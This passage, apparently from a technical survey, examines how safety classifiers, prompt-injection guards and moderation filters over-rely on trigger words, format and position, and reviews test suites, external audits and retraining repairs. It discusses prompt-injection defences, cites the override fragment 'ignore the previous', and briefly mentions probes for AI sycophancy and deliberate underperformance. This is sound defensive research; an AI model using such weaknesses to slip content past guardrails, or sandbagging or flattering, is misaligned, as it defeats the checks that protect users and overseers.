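Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made the opposite edit. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length the same. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful prompts in these datasets tend to be phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, so they relied on vocabulary as well.

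The two studies seem to conflict. In one, harmful prompts looked safe without their telltale words, while in the other, prompts without any harmful content still looked dangerous. The results probably differ because a probe learns whatever most easily separates the two classes in its training data. Wang and colleagues took most of their harmless examples from general collections of instructions and questions, which differ from lists of harmful requests in style as well as subject. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the same data, so the probes could do well without learning anything deeper.

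Other results suggest that probes rely on more than keywords when the data requires it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, which has prompts written by different people in a different way, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier fell to 0.64. So the probes had learned something beyond the words, but much of it did not carry over to new prompts. At their default threshold, they would still have blocked about a third of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

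*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found a smaller effect in probes for other kinds of behaviour, such as sycophancy and deliberately underperforming on tests. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how much other evidence remains, as it did with the film reviews.

Neutral controls matter for probes too. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe that detects attacks on AI agents that operate a computer. The probe detected one kind of attack, malicious instructions overlaid on the screen, with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then added harmless overlays that looked similar, and concluded that the probe might be reacting to the extra text rather than to malicious instructions. They planned this check only after seeing the main result, and the test set contained only 20 agent runs, but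 a similar check would be worthwhile for any team with a near-perfect detector.

### Sparse features as suspects

Some triggers, such as a condescending tone, are neither words nor rules. Sparse autoencoder features in a model might make it possible to test these too. The search would work much like counting words. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) picks out the features that are active far more often on toxic texts than on clean ones and uses them directly as a toxicity detector. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a guardrail, Qwen3Guard, and finds features that indicate which tokens are risky.

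To test a suspicious feature, a team could set it to zero inside the guardrail and measure how much the verdict shifts. Unlike editing the message, this keeps the text the same, so the correct label can't change. The neutral control would be to switch off other features that are active about as often.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) did this with a small classifier trained to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession and gender were correlated. The researchers found 67 features that contributed to its predictions, read examples of each, and judged that 55 were irrelevant to the task, such as features that promoted language associated with women. Switching these off worked as well as switching off the 55 features with the largest measured effect on the gender signal. Human judgement was therefore reliable here, though gender is easier to recognise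 from examples than most triggers would be.

*SAEBench* (2025) turns this kind of experiment into a score for sparse autoencoders:

score = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the accuracy of a classifier that learned a spurious correlation, A_abl is its accuracy with the suspected features switched off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. If these are 70%, 80% and 90%, the score is 0.5, so the suspected features account for half of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

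A feature's description is not enough to confirm that a model depends on that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that in one realistic set-up, 77% of the features that seemed to match a concept based on correlation were possibly responding to noise. The paper also found five cases in which a feature passed a strict test for either detecting a concept or influencing the model's output, but scored zero on the other. A guardrail could therefore contain a feature that reliably activates on religious language but has no effect on any verdict. The paper recommends testing each feature for its intended use and repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the autoencoder. Such features are best treated as another source of suspected triggers until studies have tested their effect on the verdicts of real guardrails.

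## Turning triggers into red-team tests

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail, so that developers can fix it. A confirmed trigger gives a red team a place to start. It can also become a permanent test, which the team reruns whenever it retrains the model, changes the threshold or switches to another company's product. The test needs harmful and harmless messages, both with and without the trigger, because a model can do well on any one of these groups for the wrong reasons.

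### The four cells

Suppose a team has confirmed that its model reacts to the word "shoot". The team collects 200 harmless messages that contain the word, such as "Can we shoot the bridal party by the lake?", and rewrites each one without it ("Can we photograph the bridal party by the lake?"). It does the same with 200 threats and checks that they are still threats after rewording. The table shows invented results.

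| | With "shoot" | Without "shoot" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 62 of 200 flagged (31%) | 10 of 200 flagged (5%) |
| Harmful | 188 of 200 flagged (94%) | 142 of 200 flagged (71%) |

The harmless messages with the word expose the false positives that the trigger causes. Those without it give the baseline false-positive rate, and the word adds 26 percentage points to it. The model misses 29% of the harmful messages without the word but 6% of those with it, so it relies on "shoot" instead of recognising threats. The harmful messages with the word also show whether a repair has made the model miss more threats. If the developers simply made the model ignore "shoot", its miss rate on these messages could rise from 6% towards 29%.

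In ordinary test data, "shoot" may appear mostly in threats and rarely in harmless messages. The model correctly classifies 94.5% of the messages that fit this pattern (harmful with the word, harmless without it), but only 70% of those that break it.

Some triggers, such as the refusal language that misled WildGuard, push the verdict towards "safe". For these triggers, harmful messages that contain the trigger expose false negatives, and harmless messages show whether the model wrongly flags text that lacks it.

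### Which triggers to test first

Building four cells takes days of work, and a search can easily confirm dozens of triggers. A simple way to rank them is

priority = N × (e₁ − e₀) × c

N is the number of messages a month that contain the trigger and on which the model could make the error in question. e₁ and e₀ are the error rates with and without the trigger, and c is the cost of one error. The figures below are also invented.

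| Trigger | Messages a month | Excess error | Extra errors | Cost of one error | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shoot" in harmless messages | 40,000 | 26 points | 10,400 | 1 | 10,400 |
| Name of a small religion in harmless messages | 1,500 | 45 points | 675 | 5 | 3,375 |
| Refusal language in harmful responses | 2,000 | 30 points | 600 | 20 | 12,000 |

Refusal language causes the fewest extra errors but ranks first because each one lets harmful text through. If those errors had a weight of 15 instead of 20, it would rank below "shoot". The weights are a policy decision, so the team should try several values and check whether the order changes. Adding up errors also undervalues small groups. The religion ranks last, although the model blocks nearly half of the harmless messages in which its members name it.

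Without a weight for severity, false positives would nearly always rank above missed harmful messages, because harmful messages are rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

The error rates in the formula should come from real messages where possible, because sentences written for a test tend to be short and clear, and the model may do better or worse on them than on real traffic.

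The test messages must stay out of the training data. A model that trains on them can learn those sentences, and a good score is then no evidence that it handles other messages with the same word. Near-copies cause the same problem. If the training data contains "Can we shoot the bridal party by the river?", the same question with "lake" instead of "river" is no longer a fair test. Developers who want to retrain the model on such examples should write new ones. They also shouldn't use the test to choose a threshold.

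### HateCheck

Two handwritten public test suites are good examples to follow. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests models that detect hate speech. The researchers began with 59 candidate tests, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept the 29 for which they could write short texts with a clear correct label. Eighteen of these contain different kinds of hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a statement that condemns an insult by quoting it.

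Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 texts. At least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4%. The researchers removed the rest, along with every text from the same templates, which left 3,728. (Most of the texts come from 460 templates with a slot for the name of a group. Anyone who splits such a suite into a training half and a test half should therefore split it by template, or near-copies will end up in both.)

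The table shows the accuracy of three models on some of the tests. The results date from 2020 and early 2021, so they don't show how current models perform. Perspective and SiftNinja were commercial products, and the third was a BERT model trained on a public set of tweets.

| Texts | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6% | 84.1% | 100% |
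| Hateful statements turned harmless by a negation | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Condemnations that quote hate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Slurs that a group uses for itself | 39.5% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| All harmless texts | 36.0% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All hateful texts | 75.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

Someone who tested only harmless texts would have chosen SiftNinja, which let nearly every text through. Perspective had the best overall accuracy, at 76.6%, but a program that flagged every text would have scored 68.8%. On the same templates, the BERT model correctly classified 34.9% of the texts about women and between 69% and 74% of those about each of the other six groups.

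*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A company that moderates in several languages therefore can't just translate its list of triggers and has to run a separate search in each language.

### XSTest

The second suite, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), was designed for chatbots, but guardrail researchers often use it. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning, and another is about violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, each made with small edits to a safe one.

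Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe prompts. As with SiftNinja, testing on the safe prompts alone would have made the wrong model look better.

Röttger and colleagues point out that real users send some of the ten types far more often than others. Every day, people ask how to kill a Python process, but few ask for a fictional spy's social security number. The second kind of question can still show that a model reacts to words, but the ranking formula puts it near the bottom because it is rare.

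Current guardrails do well on XSTest. Islam and colleagues report that LR-Guard, the October 2026 guardrail that judges prompts without writing out its reasoning, wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 safe prompts (4.00%) and missed 9 of the 200 unsafe ones (4.50%). The guardrail it learned from flagged 12 safe prompts (4.80%), only two more, so the suite is now too small to rank the best models.

The same version of LR-Guard wrongly flagged 40.11% of the safe prompts in Aegis2. Different labelling rules may explain part of this, since a version trained on Aegis2 wrongly flagged only 16.46%. The version with the good XSTest score was trained on WildGuardMix, so its training data already included harmless prompts that look dangerous.

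### Trigger words in defences against prompt attacks

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a newer kind of filter, defenses against prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a user's message or a web page to make a language model obey the attacker. Some developers fine-tune the language model itself to resist these attacks, with methods such as StruQ and SecAlign. Others put a separate classifier, called a prompt guard, in front of the model.

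The researchers' trigger-stress set has 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks. They asked the language models whether each prompt was an attack. They ran the prompt guards as usual, then again after deleting the trigger words. The table shows how often each model wrongly rejected a harmless prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Trigger-stress prompts | Same prompts without the triggers |
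|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 2.2% | 7.1% | |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9% | 2.7% | |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
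| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

False rejection rates were 4 to 49 percentage points higher on trigger-stress prompts than on ordinary prompts for the guards, and at most 16 points higher for the fine-tuned models. Only ProtectAI and LakeraGuard had increases of 40 points or more, and each prompt contained three trigger words, although Li and colleagues write that a single trigger word adds 40 to 50 points for both kinds of defence.

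The last column is better evidence of the trigger words' effect than the gap between the first two, because it comes from counterfactual edits. LakeraGuard's rejection rate was 49 points higher on these prompts than on ordinary ones, but deleting the trigger words lowered it by only 11 points. Something else in the prompts, perhaps their topic or style, must account for most of the gap. For ProtectAI, the words explain 30 of the 40 points. The deletions barely changed Deepset's rate, and its main problem is that it rejects two-thirds of ordinary prompts. The set contains no attacks, so it can't show how many a guard would miss if it stopped reacting to these words.

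The study also describes two other shortcuts, one of which is position. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. But they placed Llama 3's second question in a field separate from the user's message, and StruQ trains models to give such fields less authority, so ignoring that question may be partly what the defence is meant to do. The results for Mistral are more convincing because both questions were in the same field. Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second.

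The third shortcut is topic, meaning that defences trained on a narrow range of subjects do worse on others. The fine-tuned models' average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell by about 9 to 19 points. But three of the four averages match those from the two-question test, so much of the fall may come from position. A fairer estimate uses only the first question in each pair, and on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, accuracy on these still fell by 8 to 16 points. The researchers did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the cause could also be general damage from the fine-tuning.

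### Auditing Twitch's filter from outside

Tests of this kind don't require access to a moderation model's weights or training data. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which screens chat messages on the live-streaming site Twitch. They set up streams that only they could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back and the stated reason. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech datasets.

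Even at the strictest setting, the system stopped only 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, which mostly avoids slurs, it stopped 6% to 7%. Seven open language models, given only Twitch's written guidelines, each scored at least twice as high on both recall and F1.

To test whether AutoMod depended on slurs, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the neutral name of the group with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110. The edit is a valid counterfactual because the correct label is still "hateful", although adding a slur also makes a message worse. The researchers chose only messages that AutoMod had missed, so the rise from 0% to 100% does not measure how much slurs affect AutoMod's detection of hateful messages in general.

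They tested harmless messages using 20 sensitive words and phrases that are not slurs. GPT-4o wrote sentences that used them to educate people or to support a group, which Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, but only 16% of all the harmless messages in the four datasets. Together, the two experiments cover most of the four cells and suggest that AutoMod reacts to vocabulary far more than to meaning.

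The audit also unexpectedly found that some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's record of held messages. Most of them contained specific slurs, so the researchers suspect that another filter blocks certain words before they reach AutoMod. When they mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 as when they sent the hateful ones alone, which suggests that it evaluates each message independently.

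Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, and the researchers needed 30 developer accounts. A parallel 2025 audit of commercial moderation services, which Shukla and colleagues summarise, found much the same pattern, with most services missing implicit hate and blocking too many reclaimed slurs and replies that condemn hate.

### Auditing four closed classifiers

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested moderation classifiers from OpenAI, Google (two, one of which is Perspective) and Clarifai. They first measured demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of comments that a model flags:

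gap = | P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B) |

Overall, OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps in flagging rates between comments that mentioned different groups. Its rates differed by about 13 percentage points between comments that mentioned heterosexual people and those that mentioned people of other orientations. The gap was 7 points for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 3 for disability.

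A gap doesn't prove that a classifier is unfair, because the formula ignores the correct labels. If more of the comments about one group are abusive, even a perfect model will have a gap. A small gap can be equally misleading. The study's baseline flags comments at random, so it scores as almost perfectly fair but is useless. The newer Google classifier had the smallest gaps but flagged far more comments than the others, partly because it covers more kinds of sensitive topic. Comparing false-positive rates between the groups would avoid both problems.

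GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the comments, which changed the share flagged by 20 to 32 points for OpenAI's classifier, depending on the dataset, and by 5 to 17 points for the other three. Translating one sentence of each comment into German and back into English changed the share by only 1 to 6 points. For three of the four classifiers, paraphrasing mostly turned "harmful" verdicts into "safe" ones.

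Some of these changes were correct. The researchers read a sample of 300 paraphrases of harmful comments and found that 35 were no longer harmful. Others were milder but still harmful, since a language model asked to rewrite an insult tends to soften it. The figures therefore overstate how fragile the classifiers are.

The results also depend on the threshold. The audit used 0.5 for the classifiers that return scores, while Perspective's documentation recommends at least 0.7. At 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and those of the newer Google classifier grew. An auditor who wants to know what users experience has to use the platform's settings.

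### What outsiders can and cannot learn

With enough queries, an outside auditor can measure error rates on any slice, test whether a word changes the verdict, and compare several products on the same messages. If the service returns scores, the auditor can also use deletion and LIME. AutoMod reports which part of a message caused the block, so an auditor can collect suspected triggers directly from its responses.

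An outsider can't trace a trigger to its source. A model may react to a slur because of its training data, a separate blocklist or a limitation of its design, and the verdicts can look the same. An outsider also can't tell how often a trigger occurs in real traffic, a figure the ranking formula requires. Companies can change a model without notice, so an audit should record the query dates and model version, and keep the test messages so they can be rerun.

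### OpenAI's 2022 loop

A company can go further by feeding what it finds back into the model. OpenAI's account of its 2022 moderation system, by Markov and colleagues, describes an early version of this loop. It starts with active learning, in which the current model helps choose the messages that people label next. The team scored a large random sample of user traffic, then selected some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of these messages were undesired, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection.

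The second step was to look for words and phrases that the model had over-learned. A program removed tokens from each training example, one at a time, as long as the model's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving the part that kept the score high. The researchers judged that about 97% of the remaining tokens really were unsafe. But they relied partly on keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, which may share the same triggers, so the true figure could be lower. The other 3% included punctuation marks that raised the score and long fragments that the model seemed to have memorised.

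One over-learned phrase was "all immigrants", which the model could label as hateful on its own. The researchers suggest this may be because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were undesired. Those examples came from HateCheck, a test suite built to expose reliance on group names. Two-thirds of HateCheck's texts are hateful, so training on them may have taught the model a new trigger.

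Staff red-teamed the model as the last step before each release. They found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. It also reacted to words such as "black" in sentences about cats. To fix this, the team added 69,000 synthetic examples, many of which applied the same negative description to either a group of people or an object. In an experiment with these examples, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence. The drop is a good reason to rerun every test after a repair, not only the one that failed.

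### Returning the finds to the search

A message that a red team gets past the model, or that the model wrongly flags, is a new labelled error for the discovery tools. Influence functions and slice discovery could analyse a few dozen wrong verdicts on texts with "#", and attribution scores might show that other symbols have the same effect.

The team should mark these errors as red-team finds, because they are not a random sample. Suppose a random sample of traffic contains 150 false positives, of which 6 include "shoot". If the team adds 150 red-team errors that all include the word, the share of errors containing it rises from 4% to 52%, and any tool that counts words will rank it first. The team should also reserve some of the finds for future tests before using the rest to search for failure slices or retrain the model.

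Even a large collection of such tests can't reveal triggers that nobody has suspected. If an unknown trigger occurs in 1% of harmless messages, about two of the 200 harmless messages with "shoot" will contain it. Even if the model flags both because of it, the false-positive rate rises by only one percentage point. HateCheck calls this negative predictive power, meaning that failing a test reveals a weakness, while passing it shows only that this particular weakness is absent. It recommends using the suite to supplement rather than replace tests on real messages.

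Unknown triggers have to come from somewhere else, such as user complaints, open-ended red-teaming or random samples of traffic. Random samples matter most for finding harmful messages that the model confidently passes. Selecting messages with high or uncertain scores will never turn up a threat that scored 0.02, and its author won't complain. But at the rate OpenAI measured, 10,000 random prompts would contain only about two hateful threats, so a team may have to label thousands of harmless messages to find one threat that its model missed.

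## Retraining on what was found

After a team confirms that a moderation model depends on a trigger, it can change the training data or the training procedure to weaken that dependence. This often removes most of the errors on messages like those the team wrote for this purpose. The improvement is smaller on messages from other sources, and some fixes reduce false positives only by letting more harmful text through.

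### Four kinds of repair

The most direct repair is to add counterexamples, which are training texts that contain the trigger but have the opposite of its usual label. For "kill", these would be harmless questions about killing weeds or frozen programs. The team needs a way to produce them, usually a language model, and someone to check the labels.

Relabelling is the right fix when existing labels are wrong. Han and Tsvetkov, for example, found veiled abuse among posts labelled non-toxic. Relabelling requires people who can apply the policy consistently.

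Reweighting leaves the texts and labels alone and changes how much each text counts in training. For this, the team must know which texts contain the trigger, and must have some texts of every kind. Refitting the last layer uses the same information but retrains only the final step of the model, so it needs access to the weights and very little compute. (A team that can't retrain at all can still subtract the effect of the words or switch off the components responsible, as described earlier.)

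### Balancing the groups

Reweighting and refitting both start by splitting the training texts by label and by whether they contain the trigger. For example, 1,000 of 10,000 training texts might contain the trigger "kill".

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "kill" | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Without "kill" | 3,100 | 5,900 | 34% |

The simplest way to balance the four groups is to cut them all to the size of the smallest, but this throws away 96% of the data. With 100 random texts from each group, half the texts with "kill" and half of those without it are harmful, so the word no longer predicts the label.

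Weighting keeps every text. Each one gets the weight

w = N / (4 · n)

where N is the total number of texts and n is the number in the text's own group. A harmless text with "kill" then has a weight of 25, and a harmless text without it has a weight of 0.42. All four groups now count equally, but one wrong label among the 100 harmless texts with "kill" does as much damage as 59 wrong labels among the harmless texts without it. Someone should therefore check the smallest group by hand first.

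The team could also write more texts for the smallest group, harmless texts with "kill". Removing the link between the word and harm entirely would take about 1,613 new texts. Adding only 800 would make the word appear equally often under both labels, but 50% of the texts with it would be harmful, compared with 34% of the others.

Cutting and weighting also raise the overall share of harmful texts, here from 40% to 50%. A model retrained on such data tends to flag more texts of every kind, so the team has to choose the flagging threshold again, using ordinary messages.

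Balancing is harder with several triggers, because splitting the texts by label and ten triggers at once would produce 2,048 groups, most of them empty. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, which finds patterns and confirms them with edits, avoids this by handling each pattern separately. It makes four groups for each pattern, cuts them to equal size, and pools the results without duplicates. The pooled set is only roughly balanced, because the texts chosen to balance religious words can contain insults in any proportion.

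### Refitting the last layer

A model like BERT turns a text x into an embedding h(x), which its last layer converts to a probability:

p(harmful | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Deep Feature Reweighting, the best-known version of this repair, keeps h fixed and fits only w and b again on the balanced groups. It chooses the values that minimise

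Σᵢ L(xᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

where L is the loss on each text and the second term discourages large weights.

Suppose one number in h measures how threatening a text is, and another records whether it contains "kill". Ordinary training may give "kill" a large weight because it predicted the labels well. In the balanced data, the word doesn't predict the label, so refitting moves its weight towards zero and makes the model rely more on the measure of threat. If the model never learned to recognise threats that don't contain "kill", h has no measure of them, and refitting the last layer can't create one.

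This may be why results vary by task. Refitting worked best of the methods Ravuru and Srivastava tried on toxic comments. On sentence pairs, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and did not make the model more robust.

### InjecGuard's vocabulary scan

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, connected the search for triggers directly to retraining. Their guardrail of the same name detects prompt injections, using a small language model called DeBERTa. They built it in four steps:

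1. They trained a first version on about 76,000 prompts, nearly all from 20 public datasets.
2. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a suspected trigger.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens. A language model then checked that the texts were harmless.
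4. They added these texts to the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

The scan is cheap. DeBERTa has about 128,000 tokens, and at the reported speed of 15 milliseconds per input, checking them all takes about half an hour. Mistakes in the list also do little harm. If the scan wrongly suspects the word "book", the training data gains a harmless sentence about books. (The published list of training data includes only 762 of these texts, so the check presumably removed the rest.)

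To test the result, Li and Liu made NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. To find these words, they compared each word's frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then removed irrelevant words with the help of a language model and three people with security expertise. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 prompts with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people reviewed them all.

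The next table shows what each part of the training contributed. The "unusual formats" are 435 generated attacks hidden in things like emails, CSV files and web pages.

| Training | NotInject prompts passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With unusual formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With scan texts, from scratch | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
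| With both, continuing from the trained model | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| With both, from scratch | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The attacks in unusual formats made up less than 1% of the training data, yet they lowered accuracy on NotInject by 11 points. Training a guardrail on new attacks can therefore strengthen its triggers, so a team should repeat the scan whenever it adds attacks to the training data.

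Li and Liu also found that training from scratch raised accuracy on NotInject by 23 points, while continuing to train the existing model raised it by only 4. A team that hopes to save money by patching a deployed model would benefit from comparing both methods first.

The table below compares InjecGuard with other models by the share of NotInject prompts each let through, broken down by number of trigger words, and the share of attacks each caught.

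| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 91.2% | 89.4% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 53.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| PromptGuard | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 28.3% |

InjecGuard did about as well as GPT-4o and was roughly 500 times as fast. Llama Guard 3 let through nearly every NotInject prompt, but it looks for harmful content in general and missed most of the injections. Li and Liu report that InjecGuard's average across the three kinds of accuracy was 30.8% higher than that of ProtectAI, the best earlier open model, a difference of about 20 percentage points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published a revised version under the name *PIGuard*, with a lead of 30.4%.

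NotInject is a favourable test for this repair because Li and Liu gave GPT-4o-mini the same instructions for the test prompts and the extra training texts, so the model had been trained on hundreds of texts in the style of the test. A separate set of difficult harmless prompts from PINT, a benchmark made by the company behind LakeraGuard, is a better guide. On those prompts, the repair raised accuracy by 3.3 points, from 87.9% to 91.2%, compared with 23 points on NotInject.

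The number of added texts matters too.

| Texts generated | NotInject prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 71.1% |

Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy, but it beat 2,000 by only 0.24 points, and they used the test data to choose. An operator who considers a missed attack much worse than a blocked question would probably choose 500.

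### What a one-token scan misses

The scan finds only tokens that the guardrail flags on their own. Suppose a guardrail gives a neutral one-word input log-odds of −6, and a certain token adds 3. Alone, the token scores −3, a probability of about 5%, so the scan misses it. In a harmless technical question that would otherwise score −1, the same token raises the log-odds to 2, a probability of 88%, and the guardrail flags the question. Ranking tokens by their scores instead of their verdicts would catch this one. Testing each token in a few ordinary sentences would be better still, because a guardrail may score a word differently in a sentence than alone.

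A bigger gap is that the scan tests tokens one at a time, so it can miss phrases and words made of several tokens. For example, a model can react to "ignore the previous" without reacting to any of the three words alone. The scan also can't find triggers that push the verdict towards "safe", like the refusal language that misled WildGuard, because nearly every token on its own is already judged safe. Nor can it test topics, formats or a text's position in the prompt.

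In general content moderation, unlike in prompt injection detection, a single word such as a slur can break the policy. An automatic loop would treat the slur as a trigger and generate supposedly harmless texts that contain it. Some of these texts are legitimate, such as a report of abuse, but a person has to decide which flagged words to treat as triggers.

### Later tests of added counterexamples

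Newer guardrails do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* reports false-positive rates on the prompts with three trigger words of 2.7% for WildGuard, 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and 10.6% for the Granite guardrail. The rates were lower with one trigger word, at 0.9%, 0% and 1.8%, so these models still react somewhat to the words. Like Llama Guard 3, they screen for harmful content in general, and a good score on NotInject doesn't show that they can detect injections.

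Adding counterexamples to the training data can still leave many false positives. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained prompt-injection detectors with harmless prompts that look like attacks. This nearly eliminated false positives on difficult harmless prompts curated for the benchmark. But most false positives remained on difficult harmless prompts about security from public collections, and adding more training examples of the same kind did not fix this.

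One detector had an F1 above 98% on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of the public prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors and found none that gave an F1 of at least 95% while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. The best detector still flagged 23% of them on average at its most favourable threshold.

The detectors had apparently learned what the added examples looked like rather than what makes a prompt harmless. Counterexamples from the same public sources would probably have helped, though Shire and Kim did not test this. A team should therefore take as many counterexamples as it can from its own traffic and use generated ones to fill the gaps.

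Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tested InjecGuard on prompts written for six kinds of assistant, such as one for travel and one for Python code. In five of the six, it missed more than 98% of the attacks and flagged more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Such a failure would be extraordinary, because a detector that gets nearly everything wrong must be able to distinguish the two classes almost perfectly. Accidentally swapping the labels "attack" and "harmless" would produce the same figures, so the results are poor evidence about InjecGuard until someone repeats the test.

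Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own detectors on generated prompts for three of the assistants. On new prompts of the same kind, both error rates were at most about 2%. On NotInject, however, the detectors' accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 87.3% for InjecGuard. They caught 54.8% of indirect injections from another benchmark, compared with 68.3% for InjecGuard. As with Shire and Kim's detectors, the improvement was largest on texts that resembled the training data.

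### Retraining with UNMASK's patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns UNMASK found in CivilComments to retrain the toxicity models. Because each pattern is a rule, it can sort all 269,000 training comments into groups without anyone labelling the identities they mention. The table shows the results of refitting BERT's last layer on groups from different sources. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

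| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.97% ± 1.32 | 92.59% |
| Top ten PMI words | 64.80% ± 6.91 | 90.44% |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.19% ± 0.85 | 90.51% |
| A language model's untested suggestions | 65.10% ± 4.21 | 89.71% |
| UNMASK's confirmed patterns | 71.84% ± 1.94 | 90.99% |

UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points, to slightly more than the 70.1% that the original study of last-layer refitting reported with human identity labels. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66% to 72.12%. A team can therefore get most or all of the benefit of identity labels without paying for them.

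It is less clear that the identity patterns caused the improvement. The top PMI words were all insults, yet the filtered PMI words produced 9 of the 13 points. The original model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. Balancing the data raises the share of toxic comments from a small minority to half, which alone would lead the model to flag more comments and miss fewer toxic ones. Refitting the last layer on data balanced only by label would show how much of the improvement comes from this larger share of toxic comments.

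The lead over the filtered PMI words is also uncertain. The 71.84% figure comes from using only the nine patterns that passed UNMASK's stricter edit test. With all ten patterns, which had passed the same statistical tests as the PMI words, worst-group accuracy was 70.67% ± 2.79. That reduces the lead to about 2.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three training runs.

The retrained models probably still use the patterns to some extent. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edits on BERT models with refitted last layers, the average shift in the score fell by 62%.

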